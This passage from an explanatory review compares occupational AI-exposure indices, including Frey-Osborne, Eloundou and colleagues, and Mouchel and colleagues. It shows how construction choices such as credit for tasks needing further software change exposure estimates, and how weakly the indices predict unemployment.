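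The cells also left more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. Coelli and Borland assigned jobs to cells by broad occupational group, which puts all sales staff in the routine cognitive cell. Online shopping could therefore have slowed growth in that cell regardless of how routine each sales job was. The comparison ends before language models were widely used, so it is weak evidence about which approach would forecast better now.

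### What later indices measure

Later researchers mostly scored an occupation's tasks or the abilities it requires, instead of asking whether a machine could do the whole occupation. The result is usually an exposure index. Steele and Cruz compare several such indexes.

In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published an index of how suitable occupations are for machine learning. Survey respondents rated 2,069 work activities on 23 features, such as whether data were available and how much was at stake. The occupational averages all fell between 2.8 and 3.9 on a five-point scale, so the index separates occupations only slightly.

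Michael Webb's 2020 index matches verb-noun pairs in the titles of AI patents with the wording of job tasks. Wastewater treatment operators ranked as the most exposed to AI. Technical and physical jobs probably rank so high because inventors are more likely to patent equipment than a new use for a language model.

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues measured exposure to language models by having people and GPT-4 judge whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. In their main measure, a task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need additional software. Telemarketers rank near the top of both this measure and Frey and Osborne's automation list, but the two sets of scores are otherwise almost unrelated.

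Automation indices often disagree. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found that one index explained, on average, only 11 percent of the variation in another. The choice of index can also reverse the apparent effect on inequality. Frey and Osborne's scores fall as pay rises, whereas the four newest indices that Steele and Cruz plotted against salaries rise with pay.

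Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid measuring only what AI could do at the time. The index is based on Moravec's paradox and Erdil's explanation of it. Three AI models rated about 19,000 tasks on four factors:

- how much people differ in how well they do the task;
- how much training data exists for it;
- how far it relies on knowledge that people cannot put into words;
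- how far the human brain still learns it more efficiently than a neural network.

Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores have a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but a negative correlation with Frey and Osborne's.

Schaal hopes that an index built on theory will go out of date more slowly, but has not tested the index against later employment. The agreement with Eloundou and colleagues is also weaker support than it seems, because both sets of ratings came from language models and may reflect the same assumptions about which jobs AI will affect. Schaal's instructions to the models also gave software debugging as an example of a task with plenty of data.

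### How much one physical axis accounts for

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) builds an index around reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises a task and is rewarded when it does well. An AI model first classified each of 17,951 O*NET tasks by whether it needs a body. About 44 percent were classified as needing one, and these tasks scored zero.

The model rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can check the result, whether software can simulate the work and how quickly feedback arrives. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink averaged the eight ratings and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100, so 5.5 becomes 50.

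They compared the result with four versions of the index by Eloundou and colleagues, first using all tasks and then only those that passed the physical screen.

| Version of the language-model index | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, tasks that pass the screen |
|---|---|---|
| AI ratings, half credit for tasks that need more software | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Human ratings, half credit | 0.854 | −0.102 |
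| AI ratings, full credit | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| AI ratings, no credit | 0.576 | 0.549 |

A small example shows how the correlation can fall so far. Suppose two indices both give zero to a stonemason and a dishwasher. The first gives an editor 80 and a payroll clerk 60, and the second swaps those two scores. The correlation across all four jobs is 0.92, even though the indices rank the two office jobs in opposite orders.

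Much of the agreement between these detailed indices therefore seems to come from whether a task needs a body, which supports the cognitive-manual axis of the original grid. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the agreement that axis explains, because correlations usually shrink when the jobs compared are more alike, and some physical occupations have only a few digital tasks left to average. In the last row of the table, the indices still partly agree about what office work a language model can do alone.

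A single dimension captures 69 percent of the variation in the eight features, so they are less detailed than they look. The index resembles another two-axis scheme, with one axis for whether a task needs a body and one for how easily an AI system can practise it. Like Schaal's, it has not been tested against later automation.

The two indices disagree about some large groups of workers. Power plant operators and railroad conductors monitor instruments and get clear feedback, so they score high for reinforcement learning but low for language models. Musicians and chief executives have the opposite pattern, because their work is hard to check or simulate. The indices disagree in this way about jobs that account for about 8 million positions in the data, so it should eventually be possible to see which index predicted automation better.

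As in Gao and Huang's model, all wholly physical jobs score zero for reinforcement learning, so the index can't help predict which of them robots will automate first.

### How measurement choices change the answer

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) examined how much an index depends on the decisions made in building it. They had seven openly available AI models rate every task in O*NET and designed the process so that researchers can repeat it as AI improves. Like Eloundou and colleagues, they asked whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

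An occupation's score depends partly on how much credit researchers give to tasks that a chatbot could speed up only with further software, a decision that has nothing to do with what AI can do. Suppose workers in an occupation spend 35 percent of their time on tasks that a chatbot can speed up directly and 40 percent on tasks that would need further software. The occupation scores 0.35 with no credit for the second group, 0.55 with half credit and 0.75 with full credit.

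The table shows how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. The last column uses ratings that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

| Credit for tasks that need further software | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues | Adjusted ratings by Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
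| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The same ratings can thus yield an estimate of 5.5 million exposed workers or 74.1 million, depending on how much credit is given for software that hasn't been built yet. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which estimate is right, because the credit depends on how much that software ought to count today.

Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news and research passages and descriptions of working conditions, and told them to judge each task by its most time-consuming step. This also changed the count of exposed workers, from 69.0 million to 39.0 million before any adjustment to match Claude use.

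For some occupations, the adjusted new ratings differ greatly from the older ones. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

The additional detail improved predictions across occupations only slightly, raising the correlation with recorded Claude use from 0.640 for the older ratings to 0.686 for the adjusted ones. It did not generally make the models better at ranking individual tasks by whether people used Claude for them.

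Claude use is also an imperfect standard. It leaves out other AI products, and Anthropic's measure counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had already rated it as feasible. Even so, of the tasks people were using Claude for, the adjusted index rated 24 percent as unexposed. Many of these tasks involve some writing, but another step takes the most time, so AI can help without halving the total time.

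### Does combining indices help?

Frank and colleagues tested whether exposure indices predict unemployment. For each occupational group, state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated

unemployment risk = people receiving unemployment benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

If 50 former cooks in a state receive benefits and 950 cooks have jobs, the risk is 5 percent.

The 2023 preprint, Frank, Ahn and Moro's *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, gives the detailed results.

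| Information used | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey-Osborne scores | 0.1% |
| Best single index, by Arntz and colleagues | 10.7% |
| All indices together | 29.1% |
| Education, skills, state and time of year, without any index | 57.9% |
| The same information plus all indices | 76.2% |

Combining the indices therefore helped a great deal. Simpler measures did no better than detailed ones here. The typical score in an early group, which included routine cognitive and routine manual work, explained 1.5 percent of the variation, compared with 2.7 percent for the newest group. This weakens Coelli and Borland's case for the two axes, at least as a way to predict unemployment.

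However, the test used only about two dozen broad occupational groups, so it couldn't distinguish a bouncer from a police officer. Each group had around a dozen scores, so the combined model may partly have used them to identify the group and reproduce its usual unemployment. Frank and colleagues did check the model on observations not used to fit it, but a stricter check would leave out whole occupational groups and test whether the model could predict their unemployment from the scores alone.

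The results also don't show that technology caused the unemployment. Recessions and the pandemic hit some occupations harder than others, and an index can correlate with those differences by chance.

Steele and Cruz combine indices more simply, averaging five of them to give people choosing a career an estimate that doesn't depend on one set of assumptions. This is sensible, but they did not test whether the average predicts later employment. Averaging can also hide a job's high exposure to one technology when its exposure to another is low.

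### Capability, adoption and employment

Part of the confusion arises because people use the same score to predict three different things:

- Capability is whether a machine can do a task to an acceptable standard. Researchers can test this by giving the machine the task.
- Adoption is whether firms use the machine. Surveys, sales and usage records give evidence of this.
- Employment is how many people still have the job. It also depends on demand, wages and what else those people do.

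Technology that can do a task may not be widely adopted, and widespread adoption may not reduce employment. The robot Flippy can fry food, but few restaurants have adopted it. Accountants adopted spreadsheets almost everywhere, but the number of accountants rose.

Coelli and Borland's test shows that journalists and governments should not have treated Frey and Osborne's scores as forecasts of job losses. Frey and Osborne described the scores as estimates of what technology could do, so they may still have judged the technology correctly.

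An occupation's unemployment risk can rise even as its employment grows. Frank and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.13 between an occupation's share of a state's employment and its unemployment risk. In Nebraska, both rose for computer and mathematical occupations. This can happen when employers replace some workers with others who have newer skills, so a growing occupation may still be risky for the people already in it.

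Some indices combine the targets into a single number. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, multiply three estimates: how well AI can do a task, how much of the surrounding work it can handle, and how quickly firms will adopt it. They call the result displacement risk and project that by 2030, 93 percent of the 236 occupations they studied will be at moderate risk in the San Francisco area.

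The model uses the same assumed adoption rate for every task in a given place and year. In San Francisco, this rate rises from about 0.60 in 2025 to 0.91 in 2030, which raises every score there by about half even if AI doesn't improve. An occupation with a score of 0.25 in 2025 would reach 0.38 in 2030 and pass the 0.35 threshold for moderate risk. The projection therefore depends heavily on the assumed adoption rate. The formula also doesn't measure whether customers would want more of the work once it became cheaper.

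Evans doubts that any score for individual jobs can account for such changes. Few people who rated occupations for exposure to smartphones in 2005 would have put taxi drivers near the top, because ride-hailing apps did not yet exist. The internet barely changed what made a good journalist, but it took away the classified advertising that paid journalists' salaries.

These examples are persuasive about single occupations, but Evans chose them because they were surprising. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew far more slowly in routine cognitive work than in other work, as economists using the two-axis model would have expected. Forecasts for broad groups can therefore be useful even when forecasts for particular jobs fail. To compare a more detailed model fairly with the two-axis model, its makers would need to publish their scores in advance and state which of the three targets they are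 predicting.
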